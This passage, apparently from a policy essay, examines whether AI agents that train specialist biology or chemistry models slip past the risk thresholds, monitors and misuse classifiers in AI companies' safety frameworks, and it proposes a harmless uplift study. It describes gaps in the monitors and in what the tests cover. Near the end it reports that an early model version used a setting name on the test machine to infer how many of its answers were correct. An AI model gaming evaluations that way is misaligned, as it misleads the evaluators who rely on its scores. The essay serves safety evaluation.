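OpenAI's safeguards at High don't address this danger. Protecting the weights from theft doesn't stop a customer who can pay for access. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is departing from the user's instructions, such as making destructive changes nobody requested, but an agent that trains a harmful model at the user's request shows no such sign. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company could spend heavily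 on safeguards for a research threshold without making this kind of misuse any harder.

OpenAI's planned revision of its framework may not change this. OpenAI intends to combine monitoring, alignment and security, and it describes all three mainly as ways to control what its models do. Safeguards against malicious customers would then still depend on the domain thresholds.

### Safeguards that come from a domain threshold

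One model often crosses several thresholds. GPT-6 Astra was below High for self-improvement, but OpenAI still had to protect it against misuse because of its ratings in biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a hazardous subject. When it does, a second model reads the response and blocks it if the risk is high. Astra also refuses many requests itself, and scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to severe biology prompts. An undisguised request to train a model for a biological weapon would very probably fail.

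These defences are less certain to work when the hazardous subject is only the source of the data. Most of the work in the leaf-disease job concerned files, learning rates and validation scores, as it would in almost any field. A monitor would have to judge the purpose of the whole project, because single responses reveal little about it. OpenAI already assesses cyber risk across whole operations, since steps that are acceptable individually can add up to an attack.

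For biology, OpenAI reasons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which gives the safeguards many chances to work. A specialist model could weaken this assumption, because the user needs the agent that builds it only until training ends and can then run the finished model without monitoring. But a model that makes predictions doesn't do laboratory work, so the user would probably have to come back to the agent for help with later steps.

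### What the domain thresholds count

On paper, the domain thresholds cover help that a model gives through a second model it builds. Their baselines also make the agent's contribution harder to dismiss. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI, so the model would still count as having crossed the threshold even if a user could get similar help from a rival's new agent.

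The tests cover less than the wording of the thresholds. In biology, only OpenAI's tests for Critical let the model build or use a specialist tool, and even those limit how much training it can do. OpenAI supplies no graphics processor for the virus-shell test, so a model can fit a small predictor but has little scope to train a large one. In the test that supplies existing biological AI models, Astra had an error of 13.13, so even with specialist tools it did not reach OpenAI's warning level of 9.40 or lower.

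SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological AI models comes closest to measuring skill at building specialist models, but OpenAI reports the result without a warning level. OpenAI could therefore take a high score into account without having to take any specific action.

Coverage of chemistry is weaker. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses its biology tests as indicators for both. It puts biology first because biology is the more severe threat. But specialist models in chemistry use different data, so an agent could be better at building them than its biology scores suggest.

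The cybersecurity tests measure whether the agent itself can find and exploit software flaws. It can write its own programs during the tests, but no test is designed to measure whether it can train a second model. This omission matters less than in biology, because an agent that can already attack hardened software has less need of a specialist model, and Astra reached Critical without one. Anthropic's policy has no separate cybersecurity threshold, so some other part of the policy would have to cover a harmful specialist model in that field.

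A gap remains if Trainer knows very little biology. It would fail questions about laboratory work and fall below High in biology, and it is probably below High in self-improvement too. OpenAI's framework would then require no misuse safeguards, even if Trainer could turn a suitable dataset into a strong biology model.

A company might create such a model while trying to be careful. If it removed hazardous biology from a model's training data, the model would do worse on direct biology questions but might still be excellent at machine-learning engineering. Biology tests would correctly measure the loss of knowledge but could still underestimate what a user might achieve with the model.

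### For and against a separate threshold

Biosecurity researchers initially divided the risks from AI into two groups. Language models might make dangerous knowledge accessible to novices, while biological AI models might extend what experts could do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) argues that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological tools. Such an agent could combine the two risks by giving a novice a tool that once required an expert.

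One argument against a separate threshold is that the skill is already widespread. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, whereas a few well-funded companies dominate frontier language models. Thousands of academics can evidently do this work without a frontier agent. But the thresholds for novices are meant to stop people without specialist training, and most would-be attackers may lack the skill even if it is common in universities.

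AutoML programs already let people train models without understanding every setting, but the programs need suitable data and a well-defined goal. An agent that can also find its own training data and recover from failed runs, as in PostTrainBench, offers considerably more help. It is unknown how much such an agent would help a novice build a working specialist model, because neither MLE-bench nor PostTrainBench compares people with and without an agent.

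Restrictions at a few companies might also achieve little, because a determined user could switch to another model. One from DeepSeek already does well on MLE-bench competitions. Google considers the safeguards on rival models when deciding how much protection is enough. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These provisions are reasonable for one release, but if every company relied on them, the least careful developer would set the standard for a skill that several models share.

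Data and expertise may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Das and colleagues' crop model did far worse on noisy photographs than on tidy ones, although the procedure was the same. In the biology tests, OpenAI's partners supplied measurements that an attacker would have had to obtain or produce, and Astra still fell short of the warning levels. The need for data and expertise is the strongest objection to treating skill at model training as dangerous in itself. The objection is weaker where good data are public, and agents can help find and clean such data. Where data are the limit, protecting the most hazardous datasets could do more good than a new capability threshold.

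The last objection is that domain thresholds are already based on outcomes, so a second threshold would count the same danger twice. That would be convincing if the tests were as broad as the definitions, but a company that never lets a model train a tool can't know how much harm doing so would make possible, and Trainer could fall below both kinds of threshold.

OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability can help in designing a new threshold. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Applied machine-learning engineering is easy to measure, and Righetti and colleagues describe a plausible route to harm. Whether the danger is new depends on the user. An expert could train specialist models in 2021, but a novice generally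 could not, and the "net new" criterion allows for differences in cost, scale and the person involved.

The ability to build specialist models doesn't easily meet OpenAI's severity criterion, because most such models, such as a leaf classifier, can't kill thousands of people. The severe cases all involve a hazardous field, where a domain threshold already exists or could exist. OpenAI's criteria therefore support testing the ability within those fields more than they support a general limit on it.

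### Three possible remedies

Google's tracked levels are a precedent for a lower threshold with lighter safeguards. Google could create one for applied machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same. Trainer would then reach that threshold, but so would most leading agents, since they already do well on MLE-bench. Nearly all the people affected would be harmless users such as the farm adviser.

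Broad restrictions are particularly inefficient when misuse is rare, so restrictions work better when they depend on the field. As an invented example, suppose customers start a million training jobs, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful jobs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag roughly ten harmful jobs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If a first filter could reliably narrow the search to the 10,000 jobs in hazardous fields, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, and about one flag in 11 would be correct.

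A company could instead extend its domain tests by giving the agent data, a graphics processor and enough time to train a specialist model. If that model gave novices meaningful help, the existing biology threshold and its safeguards against misuse would apply. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for biology gives approved organisations more freedom but keeps monitoring in place. OpenAI could adapt it so that legitimate scientists could still build specialist models.

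Such tests would be expensive and hard to interpret. OpenAI says setting warning levels for its new biology tests is difficult. A realistic test might also create the hazardous model it was designed to prevent, so testers would have to use harmless substitutes and then judge how well the results apply to hazardous models.

The easiest option is to treat existing applied scores as early warnings. If a model scored high, the company would have to run the domain tests with training allowed, although the score would not prove that the model was dangerous. Google's alert thresholds work similarly. When a model reaches one, Google investigates further and can raise the threshold if the model is still far from the critical level. The leading agents would always trigger an alert based on MLE-bench, so the alert would be more useful for deciding which smaller or more specialised models need the full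 tests.

The second and third remedies work well together because a company can use applied scores to identify a model like Trainer and domain tests to determine whether its skill creates a severe danger. A new tracked level would add little unless a company refused to change its domain tests.

### A test on a harmless task

Before building expensive domain tests, a company could find out how much an agent helps novices to train any specialist model at all. Leaf diseases on a garden plant would be a suitable subject, if no public collection of photographs or finished classifier existed for that plant. The test could proceed as follows:

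1. Collect 6,000 new photographs from 12 gardens and ask plant pathologists to label them.
2. Give the 2,000 photographs from four of the gardens to an outside tester, who keeps them secret.
3. Ask ten experienced engineers to train classifiers on the other 4,000 without the agent. Use their median accuracy on the secret photographs as the pass mark, and decide in advance how large a benefit from the agent would count as a warning.
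4. Recruit 120 people with a basic technical education who have never trained a model. Assign half of them at random to use the agent. Give both groups AutoML software, a graphics processor and internet access, but block other AI assistants.
5. Within each group, give half the people all 4,000 labelled photographs and the other half only 200.
6. Allow everyone five days, and record what the agent does. Nobody gets feedback from the secret photographs.
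7. Have the outside tester run each finished classifier on the secret photographs, check for leakage and compare how many people in each group pass.

The comparison group has AutoML, so the result would show what the agent adds to existing tools. Varying the number of photographs would test whether data are the real limit. The tester should also check that file and setting names don't give away clues to the answers. When OpenAI retired one of its biology tests, it reported that early versions of Astra had used the name of a setting on the test machine to work out how many answers were correct.

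Suppose 36 of the 60 people with the agent pass (60%), compared with 12 of the 60 without it (20%). The gap is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or about 8 points, so the 95% range is roughly 24 to 56 points. The agent would clearly have helped. If 27 of the 36 people who passed with the agent had 4,000 photographs, the pass rate among people with the agent would be 90% with plenty of data and 30% with little. Scarce data would then remain a serious obstacle even for people with an agent.

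A small gap could have two causes. If hardly anyone passed in either group, the agent gave novices little practical help and would be less likely to help them in a harder field. If almost everyone passed in both groups, the task was too easy to measure the agent's contribution, and the tester would need to repeat the study with a harder one.

A large gap would show that the agent can supply engineering skill that a novice lacks. The company would then have good reason to let the agent train tools in its biology and chemistry tests, even if the agent itself did badly on direct questions about those subjects. The gap would not show that the agent could help anyone build a weapon, because leaf photographs are much easier to collect than laboratory measurements and a classifier is only one kind of specialist model.
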